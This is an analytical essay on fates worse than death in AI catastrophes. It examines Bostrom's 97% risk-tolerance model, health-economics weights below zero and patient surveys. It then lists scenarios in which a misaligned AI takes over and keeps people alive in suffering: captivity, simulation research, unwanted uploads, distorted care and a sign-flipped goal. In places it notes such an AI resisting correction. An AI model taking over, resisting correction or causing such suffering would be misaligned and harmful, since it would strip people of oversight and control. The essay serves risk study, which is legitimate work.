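# Fates worse than death in AI catastrophes, and how they change a self-interested gamble on AI

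## The choice between an AI gamble and ordinary mortality

A fate worse than death is a future that is worse for the person living it than dying at its start would have been. Some people argue from self-interest that a person who is going to die anyway should accept a high risk of dying from advanced AI in return for a chance of a much longer life. They usually treat death as the worst thing that could happen. If a person could instead survive an AI catastrophe in conditions worse than death, the gamble is worth less to them, by an amount that depends on how likely those conditions are, how bad they are, and how long they last.

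Ordinary mortality means ageing and dying of the usual causes in a world without superintelligent AI. Superintelligent AI would far outperform people at practically every kind of thinking, including scientific research. The AI gamble is to build such a system, which could lead to a much longer life, death or something worse than death. Hardly anyone can make this choice alone, since companies and governments control the technology, but anyone can ask which option to hope for.

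The danger in the gamble comes mainly from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* uses the stock example of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone without any ill will, because the Earth and everything on it are made of matter that could become paperclips. It would first need a takeover, in which misaligned AI gains effectively all power over human affairs. After a takeover, each person's fate would depend on the AI's goals and on what use, if any, it had for people in pursuing them.

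Self-interest seems to favour a larger gamble than humanity as a whole should take, because a purely selfish person stakes only a few decades of life while humanity stakes all its future generations. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

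### The surgery comparison and the 97% figure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long prominent in work on human extinction risk, has since developed the argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares developing AI to surgery on a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for very little. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal cardiac event that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher risk of death during surgery, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. It may be sensible for this patient, even though it would make no sense for a healthy person.

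In Bostrom's comparison, everyone alive is the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he answers the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for another paper. That restriction makes his calculation well suited to the self-interested person's question, whether or not it is a good guide to policy.

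In his simplest model, a person today has 40 years left on average, a rounded figure based on a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08%. When the yearly risk stays constant at m, average remaining life is 1/m years, so a risk of roughly 0.07% gives about 1,400 years.

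Now let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. The person gets 1,400 years with probability 1 − x, and nothing with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 0.97. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept any risk of death up to about 97%. The limit is so high because the 40 years they would risk are only about 3% of the 1,400 they would have if the gamble succeeded.

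Bostrom then lets life get better as well as longer. He uses quality weights, which are numbers for how good a year of life is: 1 for a good year, 0 for being dead, and below 0 for a year worse than being dead. Write q₀ and m₀ for the quality weight and yearly death rate without superintelligence, and q₁ and m₁ for the same quantities after a successful launch. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

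x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With 40 years of ordinary life as the alternative throughout, Bostrom's cut-offs are as follows.

| Remaining years after success | Quality of life compared with now | Highest tolerable risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | the same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 | ten times as good | 99.7% |
| 60 | the same | 33.3% |
| 60 | twice as good | 66.7% |
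| 60 | ten times as good | 93.3% |

As the lower half of the table shows, the tolerable risk would drop to one in three if superintelligence added only 20 years and left ageing untouched. The 97% figure therefore depends on assuming a very long life. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom conceded that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". He also denied that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It shows only the level of risk up to which a launch increases life expectancy.

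Two further assumptions push the figure up. The model values a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one, though Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. It also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions in later models, which mostly concern how long to wait for safer AI, and discounting future years matters a good deal. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, quality of life stays the same and waiting does not make AI safer, he finds that it is better to launch at a 20% risk of catastrophe and never to launch at 50%. By the same arithmetic, the cut-off is about 44%.

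### Where worse fates drop out

All of these refinements keep the assumption that matters most here, that no outcome is worse than death. In the simple model, a launch gives the person either a long life worth living or immediate death, and death scores zero. Bostrom specifies that both quality weights are positive, so no life in the model can score below death, and the most a person can lose is the 40 years they would otherwise have had. If q₁ is negative, the long lifespan makes the gamble worse, because 1,400 bad years are worse than 40.

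The surgery comparison gives little support for leaving out fates worse than death. A heart patient may die during surgery, recover, or survive with a severe stroke, which some patients dread more than dying. A surgeon who quoted only the death rate would leave out something those patients want to know.

Bostrom concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, "plausibly as high as 100% with the given assumptions", because the 97% is a limit on the chance of extinction and misaligned AI might not kill everyone. If misalignment were certain but killed only half of humanity, each person's chance of death would be 50%, well below 97%. Survival on that scale is plausible. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, another LessWrong post, puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%.

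But Bostrom's inference holds only if the survivors do well. With half of humanity dead, the other half would need to average more than 80 years at today's quality of life for the gamble to beat 40 years of ordinary life. Perhaps they would, if an indifferent AI left them in peace and let them use its medicine. If they only scraped by for a few decades, the gamble would be a bad one. And if they survived in conditions worse than death, a lower death toll would make the gamble worse for a self-interested person, which is the opposite of what Bostrom infers.

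People often quote a single probability of "doom", and Bostrom uses the term for the chance of human extinction. *Varieties of doom* says the word covers a distribution of AI outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. A single number for all of them doesn't much help someone work out what they would be risking.

### The missing fourth outcome

One commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Bostrom compares ordinary lives and deaths with longevity for everyone and with death for everyone, but neglects a fourth possibility, in which AI makes things much worse than killing everyone. The commenter's example was large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, perhaps under powerful humans whom the AI obeys. The commenter thought such results typical of a near miss, in which an attempt to give AI human values almost succeeds and so produces a worse result than complete failure.

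Another commenter replied that Bostrom had probably left these outcomes out on purpose. The paper covers only what Bostrom calls "mundane" considerations, which most educated modern people would understand and not find outlandish once they grant the technology. It sets aside "arcane" ones, such as aliens, theology, digital minds with moral status, and trade between superintelligences. He considers these important but hard to reason about, and thinks that introducing them at the start would obscure simpler points.

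The reply is a plausible reading of the paper's method, though it is one reader's interpretation and not something Bostrom wrote. It is weaker as a defence, because fates worse than death are not among his examples of the arcane. Some of them would involve arcane subjects, since an upload, which is a computer emulation of a person's brain, would be a digital mind. But most educated people understand the idea of a flesh-and-blood person being kept alive in misery. A third commenter argued that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane", because they occur every day, and that the medical powers Bostrom imagines imply the power to inflict far worse ones.

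That last remark is about more than terminology. Death ordinarily limits how long a bad life can last, and the AI gamble is attractive because it might remove that limit. Bostrom also mentions uploads with backup copies as a reason to think 1,400 years is too low an estimate of the life to be gained, but he makes no matching allowance for how bad a very long life could be if things went wrong.

None of this makes the fourth outcome likely. If its probability is tiny and the life in question is only slightly worse than death, the 97% would barely change, and Bostrom's omission would be a harmless simplification. Settling that requires an estimate of both quantities, because sorting the outcome into one category or the other doesn't show how much it would change the 97%.

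Other critics reject the argument on grounds other than self-interest. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom focuses almost entirely on the well-being of people alive today, when most people also care about what comes after them. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. A commenter on LessWrong noted that the paper's arithmetic treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. These are serious objections to the argument as a guide to policy, but a thoroughly selfish person could dismiss them all. The fourth outcome matters even to that person, because it might happen to them.

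### One person's risk and s-risk

Much of the literature on AI and extreme suffering is about s-risks, or suffering risks, rather than the risk to one individual. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Building on Bostrom's earlier work, they classify risks by scope (how many are affected) and severity (how bad it is for each). A stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in severity, one person's death is personal and terminal, and human extinction is global and terminal. They add a grade of severity beyond "terminal" for fates worse than death, which can also affect one person or a whole civilisation. Daniel also separates scope from severity. An s-risk needs both enormous scope and the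 worst severity, so one person's fate worse than death is not an s-risk.

An s-risk and a fate worse than death for people alive today can each happen without the other. Daniel imagines the paperclip-making AI running simulations that contain minds able to suffer, because the results help it make more paperclips. If the AI had already killed everyone, this could be an s-risk in which no one alive today suffers. Present people might even flourish while it happened, since Sotala and Gloor count an outcome as astronomical suffering even when only a fraction of a very large population is suffering. Conversely, a misaligned AI might keep a few thousand people alive for decades in conditions worse than death. That would be a catastrophe for each of them, but the total suffering would be far from astronomical.

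An estimate of s-risk is a poor stand-in for a person's own risk. That risk also depends on the chance that the person still exists when the suffering happens, perhaps as an upload, and the chance that they are among those who suffer. Both chances could be small, in which case the s-risk estimate greatly overstates the personal danger. The estimate also leaves out disasters too small to count as s-risks, in which the person could still suffer.

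To include the fourth outcome in the choice, a self-interested person has to decide when a life is worse than death, then work out how a misaligned AI could cause such a life and how likely that is. The answers go into the expected-value calculation with the chances of death and of long life. Very small probabilities need separate thought, because a bad enough outcome can outweigh all the others even when it is very unlikely. Ordinary mortality needs the same scrutiny, since a world without superintelligence also has fates worse than death.

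## Deciding when a life is worse than death

### Adding up good and bad years

The quality weights that Bostrom uses are a tool health economists use to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They multiply each weight by the number of years it lasts to get quality-adjusted life years, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 are worth eight years in full health. Being dead has a weight of zero because a dead person gains and loses nothing further. Dying can still harm a person by depriving them of good years they would otherwise have had.

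To value a whole future, multiply the length of each stretch by its weight and add the results:

V = (w₁ × t₁) + (w₂ × t₂) + …

Here w is the quality weight of a stretch and t is its length in years. The future is a fate worse than death if V is below zero. The sum leaves out the person's life before the catastrophe, because dying would not take that away.

V can be positive even if part of the life is worse than death. Suppose someone survives a takeover and spends ten terrible years at a weight of −1, so that each cancels one good year. Conditions then improve, and the person lives another 300 years at 0.8. V is −10 + 240, or 230, so the person is far better off than if they had died at the start of the ten years. Dying then would be better only if the weight for those years were below −24.

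Discounting shrinks that margin greatly. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the ten bad years count as about 8.8 years and the 300 good ones as only 24.6, so any weight below about −2.2 makes V negative. Some philosophers would also reject the sum, because they think no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering.

The example also assumes that the good centuries are certain to come. Suppose the terrible decade has a weight of −5, and afterwards the person either recovers into the 300 good years or dies. Surviving is worth it if the chance of recovery is above about 21%. But if the alternative to recovery is another 300 years at −5, the chance has to be above 89%. The fate of people who do not recover matters more here than how bad the first decade is.

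Adaptation raises the weight even when outward conditions stay the same. If a captive's life has a weight of −1 for two years and then rises to 0.2 as they adapt, the first ten years total −0.4 instead of −10, and the total turns positive after the twelfth year. A way out limits the loss. The person who never recovers has a total of −1,550 over 310 years, but if rescue, escape or death ends the situation after one year, the total is only −5. So a very large negative total requires a long life that the person cannot leave, in conditions that neither improve nor become bearable.

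### How health economists measure weights below zero

The usual way to find a quality weight is the time trade-off. *Health states worse than death* (Medscape Medical News, 2016) uses the example of blindness in one eye. An interviewer offers someone a choice between 20 years with the blindness and 15 years in perfect health, then changes the number of healthy years until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 17 healthy years, the weight is 17/20, or 0.85.

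In a related method, the standard gamble, people choose between staying in poor health and taking a gamble that will either cure them or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until the person finds the two options equally good. Bostrom's surgery comparison has this form, with death as the only bad result.

The ordinary time trade-off stops working at zero. Someone who would rather die now than spend ten years in a state will accept no healthy years at all in exchange, and the interviewer learns only that the weight is zero or lower. The lead-time version gets round this by putting some healthy years in front of the bad ones. As Sultana, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Valuation of EQ-5D Health States for Adults*, describe it, the person chooses between x years in full health and ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. If the two are equally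 good, then

x = 10 + 10w, so w = (x − 10) / 10.

A person who would settle for five healthy years to avoid the longer life has given the bad state a weight of −0.5.

Researchers have used these methods most widely with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each, which gives 3,125 possible states. Researchers interview members of the public about some of the states, fit a statistical model to the answers, and publish a value set, which gives a weight for every state. *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?*, by Vasan Thakumar, Kennedy-Martin and colleagues, counted 55 five-level value sets published by May 2025.

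The United Kingdom got a new value set in May 2026. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 adults, each of whom valued ten health states. The worst state, with the most severe level of every problem, has a value of −0.567. At that value, ten healthy years followed by ten in the worst state are as good as 4.3 healthy years. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, pain and discomfort still count the most, though anxiety and depression count for more than they did in the 1990s.

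Other value sets put the worst state in quite different places.

| Value set | Weight of the worst state |
|---|---|
| England (2017) | −0.285 |
| United Kingdom (2026) | −0.567 |
| United Kingdom, older three-level version | −0.594 |
| United Arab Emirates | −0.654 |
| Indonesia | −0.865 |
| Uganda | −1.12 |
| Iran | −1.19 |

The English figure comes from *EQ-5D population norms for England* and the Emirati one from *A Value Set for EQ-5D-5L in the United Arab Emirates*. The last three come from the review by Sultana and colleagues. Some of the variation reflects differences in method more than differences in how people view illness. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, found that 5.1% of health states were rated worse than dead in the English set, compared with over a third in the older British one. A decline in people's fear of illness is unlikely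 to explain such a large difference.

Sultana and colleagues suspect that some respondents did not understand the task in countries where many answers were negative. Others may have understood it but been thinking of their families. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana for *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, and some preferred death partly to avoid the financial burden on themselves and their relatives. A selfish person working out the AI gamble would want a number that excludes concern for relatives.

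### Why a scale for illness cannot price torment

Neither −0.567 nor −1 can be taken as the weight for the worst thing that could happen to a survivor, because the design of the interview sets the lower limit. With L healthy years before T bad ones, the lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives a weight of −L/T. With ten years of each, the limit is −1, so someone who would give up 30 healthy years to avoid the bad ones gives the same answer as someone who would give up only ten. With ten healthy years before a single bad year, the limit would be −10.

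The weights below −1 in the table come from models in which an answer of −1 may mean something lower. They are guesses about how much lower people would have gone, and those people were thinking about illness.

The EQ-5D also has no question about captivity, isolation, cruelty, or the knowledge that a situation will never end. Respondents imagine being very ill, presumably with other people trying to help them. *Does context matter?* compared how people valued the same health states when described either without context or as those of a palliative patient with three months to live and limited support. With the added context, the share of states valued as worse than dead rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the United Kingdom. If a short prognosis and limited support can double the share, adding deliberate harm could raise it much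 more.

The interviews also concern only ten years or so, and multiplying the result by several hundred years assumes that every year is equally bad. Later years could be worse because of despair or better because people adapt, and no survey has followed anyone for a century to find out.

Deliberate, prolonged torment would combine the extreme pain and fear of the worst EQ-5D state with much that the questionnaire leaves out, so its weight should be lower than −0.567. Any specific figure below that, whether −1, −10 or −100, is an assumption based on judgement.

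### What very ill people say

Surveys of patients help show where ordinary people draw the line between a bad life and one worse than death. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), the physician Emily Rubin and her colleagues Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 inpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016. All were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease, and none had a recorded limit on life-sustaining treatment. The patients rated ten states on a five-point scale: worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better, or much better.

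Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reports that about 70% of respondents rated each of three states as equal to or worse than death: incontinence of bowel and bladder, reliance on a breathing machine, and being unable to get out of bed. About 60% gave that rating to being confused all the time, 55% to needing a feeding tube, and just over half to needing care around the clock. Slightly more than half rated incontinence strictly worse than death, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette.

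The patients were much less troubled by some other states that healthy people might expect to dread. Fewer than 15% rated using a wheelchair, being in constant moderate pain, or being confined to home as equal to or worse than death (Albert 2016, *Worse than death?...Dependence*). More than half considered life in a nursing home better than death, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*. These patients seem to have feared dependence on machines and other people more than moderate pain or confinement.

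Rubin told Medscape that she "would not take this data too literally", and doubted that most people with incontinence would choose to die. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she explains that each question named a single problem, and people tend to give too much weight to whatever a question draws their attention to. Some patients may also have pictured the general decline that often, but not always, comes with incontinence. Most of the patients were not in the states they were rating.

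Albert Wu, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, thought the five-point scale was too crude and the percentages were misleadingly high. The scale is also limited as a way to value a gamble because it has only one step below death, so a patient who thought a state slightly worse than death gave the same answer as one who thought it unbearable. Wu preferred methods such as the time trade-off, which he had helped use with very old patients about two decades earlier.

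In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients at four academic medical centres how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health as equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. Only 30.7% called their quality of life excellent or very good, but 68.6% would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health.

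At the other extreme, 25 patients (6%) would have accepted two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the whole year. Some may have thought their lives worse than death, but the researchers could not tell, because they used the ordinary time trade-off, which cannot give a value below zero.

The researchers also interviewed the people who would make decisions for the patients if necessary. These surrogates overestimated how much time the patients would give up, and one in five was wrong by at least three months in the year. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

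Tsevat's patients were valuing the lives they had, while Rubin's were mostly imagining lives they might come to have. This difference largely explains why Tsevat's patients seemed so attached to life in poor health and Rubin's so ready to call it worse than death. But the comparison is imperfect, because Tsevat's sample left out anyone too ill or confused to follow the interview, and those patients may have had the worst lives.

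### Why people in a state rate it higher than people outside it

Tsevat attributed his result to adaptation. In the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, he mentions earlier interviews with people who had HIV or AIDS, many of whom would not trade any time for better health. Their answers stayed much the same as the disease progressed. Advisory Board describes a similar gap in a 2004 study. Most healthy people said they would refuse treatment to prolong a low-quality life, but nearly all the dying people with such a life would take any treatment offered, even for a few more days.

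In *States worse than death*, Peace objects that Rubin should have asked people who live with these conditions. Peace, a disabled academic and activist, had experience of six of the ten, including incontinence and needing care all the time, and he called the quality of his life quite good. He treats incontinence as a practical problem to manage. His testimony shows that these conditions need not make a life worse than death, though one person's testimony cannot show how most people would feel.

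Only part of the gap comes from healthy people's mistakes. People who found a condition unbearable may have died or refused an interview, leaving more resilient people to answer. Someone who has given up hoping for much may also rate a poor life highly without feeling any better. Ratings also shift over time in both groups. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a study of 50 elderly people, which found their views of what was worse than death only moderately stable over 5 to 16 months.

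People judging what life would be like after an AI catastrophe haven't experienced it, so the same bias probably affects their answers. If a survivor's life resembled disability or confinement, it would probably be better than they expect. That assumption is much less safe for deliberate torment. People adapt to a steady condition by reorganising their lives around it, usually with help. An AI tormenting someone could keep changing the conditions, and one able to alter minds might prevent adaptation altogether.

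Company may matter as much as comfort. In an episode from SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), the physician Catherine Auriemma discusses interviews with 29 seriously ill older people. Their examples of states worse than death most often involved being a burden on loved ones or being unable to keep up human connections. By that standard, captivity among friends would be very different from captivity alone, even with the same food and medical care.

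### Three accounts of welfare and three kinds of survival

Weights from interviews don't show what makes a life go well or badly. Philosophers mostly give three kinds of answer. Hedonists think a life is good for someone to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Preference theorists think it depends on how far the person gets what they want, or usually what they would want if they understood their situation. Objective-list theorists think that things such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and that things such as pain are bad.

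The three accounts agree about severe pain and diverge about gentler kinds of survival.

| | Pleasure and pain | Preference satisfaction | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant severe pain | Worse than death | Worse than death for most people | Worse than death on most lists |
| Comfortable captivity | Better than death | Better than death for most people | Probably better than death |
| Contentment produced by altering someone's mind | Better than death | Depends on which preferences count | Disputed |

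A hedonist would judge constant severe pain worse than death unless the person has pleasures great enough to make up for it, which is hard to imagine. Most people would want the pain to end, even if that meant dying. On an objective-list view, pain is bad in itself and also makes it hard to think, work or enjoy company. The exceptions are people with a strong reason to go on, such as a child who needs them or a good chance of recovery. The pain has to be severe, since few of Rubin's patients considered constant moderate pain as bad as death.

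Suppose a misaligned AI keeps someone in a pleasant enclosure, with good food, medicine, books and company, but never lets them leave or have any say in how the world is run. A hedonist would call this a good life if it felt like one. The captive's wish for freedom will never be satisfied, but almost everyone has some strong preference that never will be, and wanting freedom is not the same as wanting to die. Some people would sincerely rather die than live this way, and on the preference account it would be a fate worse than death for them.

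An objective-list theorist would say the captive lacks freedom and perhaps any serious achievement. But lacking a good thing only brings a life closer to zero. A life falls below zero only if the bad in it outweighs the good, and a captive with friends and interests still has much that is good. An objective list could also count domination as a harm in itself, and a theorist who thought it a very grave harm could conclude that the captive's life is worse than death.

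Altered contentment is the hardest of the three. Suppose an AI changes a person's brain so that they are happy whatever happens to them. A hedonist would have to call the result good, possibly better than any life today. A preference theorist has to decide which preferences count, because the person may have hated the idea before the change and have no complaint after it. On an objective-list theory, the pleasure might count for something, or for very little if the person no longer understands their situation or cares about anyone in it.

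If the alteration left nothing of the person's memories, character and attachments, the contented being could be someone else, and the original person would in effect have died. Their own future would then be worth zero, whatever the new being's life was like.

Doctors and ethicists already disagree in much the same way. Fiester, in *Surrogate Wars*, uses the phrase "value-negative existence" for a clinician's judgement that a patient's pain and suffering outweigh any benefit of living on. She also describes a widespread view that severe loss of mental capacity can by itself make death preferable. Permanent unconsciousness contains no pleasure or pain, so a hedonist would value it at zero. Yet *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cites several studies in which people, including physicians, regarded a persistent vegetative state as worse than death. They must have been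 counting something besides pleasure and pain.

### Common errors

Calling any loss of freedom a fate worse than death, as people discussing AI often do, is a strong claim. If comfortable captivity has a weight of 0.3 and lasts 1,400 years, it is worth 420 good years, over ten times the 40 that Bostrom allows for ordinary life. A reader who finds that absurd may doubt that a very long life is worth so much, or may think captivity deserves a weight well below 0.3. Both positions are reasonable, but doubts about the value of a very long life apply equally to the 1,400 good years that make the AI gamble attractive.

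It is also a mistake to decide whether a life is worse than death by comparing it with life today or with the future people hoped AI would bring. Life under an indifferent AI could be far worse than either and still be better than death. Grief for other people and outrage at what has happened to humanity lower a person's quality weight, sometimes by a lot, but they do not automatically push it below zero.

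Outcomes worse than death also vary widely in how bad they are. A year at −0.1 and a century at −10 are both worse than death, but the second is 10,000 times worse than the first. The kind of AI failure therefore matters a great deal, because some failures could leave survivors in poor conditions briefly, while others could keep them in terrible conditions for centuries.

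## Listing how people could survive a misaligned AI and suffer

How a survivor fares depends largely on why the AI left them alive. An AI that keeps people for research will treat them differently from one that holds them hostage, and will stop at a different point. The simplest expectation is that an AI with no interest in people would kill them, but there are five exceptions. An AI could keep people because they are useful or because keeping them takes few resources, care for them in a distorted way, pursue the reverse of human values, hold them hostage against a rival, or obey cruel human masters.

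### Why indifference usually kills

Nate Soares argues for that expectation in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Living things contain energy that an AI could use. Even if it ignored them, it would probably want the Sun's energy, and enclosing the Sun to collect it would freeze the Earth. Killing people would also be a simple way to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky also argue that people wouldn't be useful enough for an AI to keep. They point to chess, where a person and an AI playing together do better than a person alone but worse than an AI alone. If an AI wanted a range of opinions, it could build minds that differ from one another more than people do.

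An indifferent AI gains nothing from anyone's suffering. To torment people for years, it would have to feed, guard and heal them, and an AI that only wants paperclips would use those resources to make paperclips instead.

But in the comments, the person who put the chance of billions of deaths near 50% guessed that killing everyone would add only a billionth to a trillionth to an AI's resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or helping aliens. On this view, even a slight preference for or against people would matter more to an AI than the resources. Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly, because he thinks making it do so is almost as hard as solving alignment, which means giving AI the goals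 its developers intend.

If keeping people alive takes so few of an AI's resources that it could do so for a slight reason, it could also keep them in terrible conditions for a slight reason. The small amount of resources needed therefore weakens the argument that an AI wouldn't torment people, as well as the argument that it would kill everyone.

An indifferent AI could also cause suffering as a by-product of something useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* compares this to slavery. Slaveholders caused most of their victims' suffering in pursuit of other aims, and allowed it because they gave those victims so little moral consideration. An AI might do the same wherever the most efficient way to get something done involved a mind that suffered.

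In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) expects most of the suffering from an uncontrolled AI to occur in the workers and simulations it creates to achieve its goal. Gloor adds that an AI with a modest goal could be worse than one with a greedy goal. A paperclip maximiser can't make paperclips from the resources it spends on research. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no other use for its remaining resources, so it could run far more simulations in case they proved useful.

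People alive today would be among the victims only if the AI found a use for them in particular, or for copies of them.

### Captivity, research and unwanted copies

Suppose an AI has a slight reason to keep people alive, such as a preference left over from training or a worry about how some other powerful being would react to their deaths. It wants the Earth for something else, so it moves a few thousand people into sealed shelters. Whether life there is worse than death depends on what the AI's preference is about. The shelters could be pleasant if it wants people to live decently. But if it only wants a certain number of living human bodies, it has no reason to provide company, pain relief or anything to do, and has a reason to prevent suicide.

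*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity at all has no reason to do it less than perfectly within the resources it sets aside. That is a good reason not to expect squalor through incompetence or neglect. But an AI that only wanted living bodies could keep its captives alive perfectly and still leave them wretched.

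Shelters of this kind would probably be bad for each captive for decades, not centuries, because an AI that wants a human population but doesn't care which humans are in it can let the first captives age and die and keep their descendants.

An AI might also keep people because it found them interesting, as people keep animals in zoos. If it tried to recreate their natural conditions, as good zoos do, it might include the hunger and untreated disease that were part of life for most of human history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it very unlikely that an AI would keep people alive as relics. If it did care about its own history, they think it might preserve brains, or a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living, the AI sells a copy of the record to distant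 aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes.

A stored record of a person feels nothing, so being stored is no worse for that person than death unless someone runs the record. Whether it is then worse than death depends on who runs it and why.

Research is a more practical reason to keep people. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, describe an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study psychology and sociology, and destroys them afterwards. Some of those situations would be frightening or painful, and the AI might leave the distress in because removing it would make the results less accurate. Each experiment would end once the AI had its answer. Studying living people is slower and takes more resources, so an AI would probably want them mainly early on, before it could simulate them well, or as originals to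 copy.

Being copied against one's will is the most worrying of these possibilities, because suffering could continue after the body dies. An AI could pause an uploaded mind, restart it or make thousands more from the same scan, and none of them would age. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Someone who is sure it would not be can view its fate as terrible but as happening to someone else.

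Work is a weaker motive for keeping uploads. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones, but he was imagining a world where most minds are uploads that work constantly. A superintelligence could presumably design better workers than copies of human beings, and would then have no further use for the copies.

### Distorted care

Near misses are dangerous because people are much more likely to survive if the AI's goal requires them to. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, gives an example called MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it builds have slightly abnormal brains and suffer from severe mental illness. Gloor describes a similar failure, in which the AI's goal specifies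 human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them, but a mistake or loophole makes those conditions bad.

A well-meant goal can backfire among people too. Tomasik mentions that the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy has become a trade. Some organisations order birds in bulk to set them free, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. People trap these birds for release only because others care about animals.

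Both AI examples concern new creatures, but an AI with a wrong definition of happiness might apply it to people who are already alive. If it judged happiness by what people told it, it could make them unable to complain and count their silence as contentment. Or it might define health so narrowly that it kept people physically fit but ignored their misery and loneliness.

An AI that cared about people might also want to improve them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature might still like to alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals. An AI fond of humanity could find some human states of mind equally objectionable and breed people without music or loneliness. Losing music would be sad but not torment, and if the altered people were content, whether their lives were worse than death would depend on the theory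 of welfare.

Sotala and Gloor also worry that an AI could learn real human values but give them the wrong weights. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could accept a great deal of suffering to satisfy them.

In all these cases the AI is trying to look after people, so it might keep them alive for centuries. Tomasik expects such an AI to work out eventually what its designers meant, but that would help only if it cared. The most likely way for people to escape is to keep the power to correct the AI or shut it down, which they would lose in a takeover.

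### A reversed goal

Suppose designers write down everything people value as a function V, which gives every possible future a number, higher for better futures. They build an AI to maximise V, but an error flips the sign, so it pursues the future with the lowest value of V. The more accurately V describes what people care about, the closer that future is to what they most dread. If V ranks torment below extinction, the AI would keep people alive and make them suffer rather than kill them.

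This is the worst of the five routes, because the AI would be trying to make people's lives as bad as possible and to prolong them. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects an AI with a fixed goal to protect that goal from change, so probably only a stronger opponent or a physical limit would stop it.

Tomasik calls this case SignFlip and describes it as a "hopefully unrealistic" toy example. Error-correcting memory could fix a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and separate teams could check one another's work. Human error is harder to rule out. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers who sent the email got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a correctly typed reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

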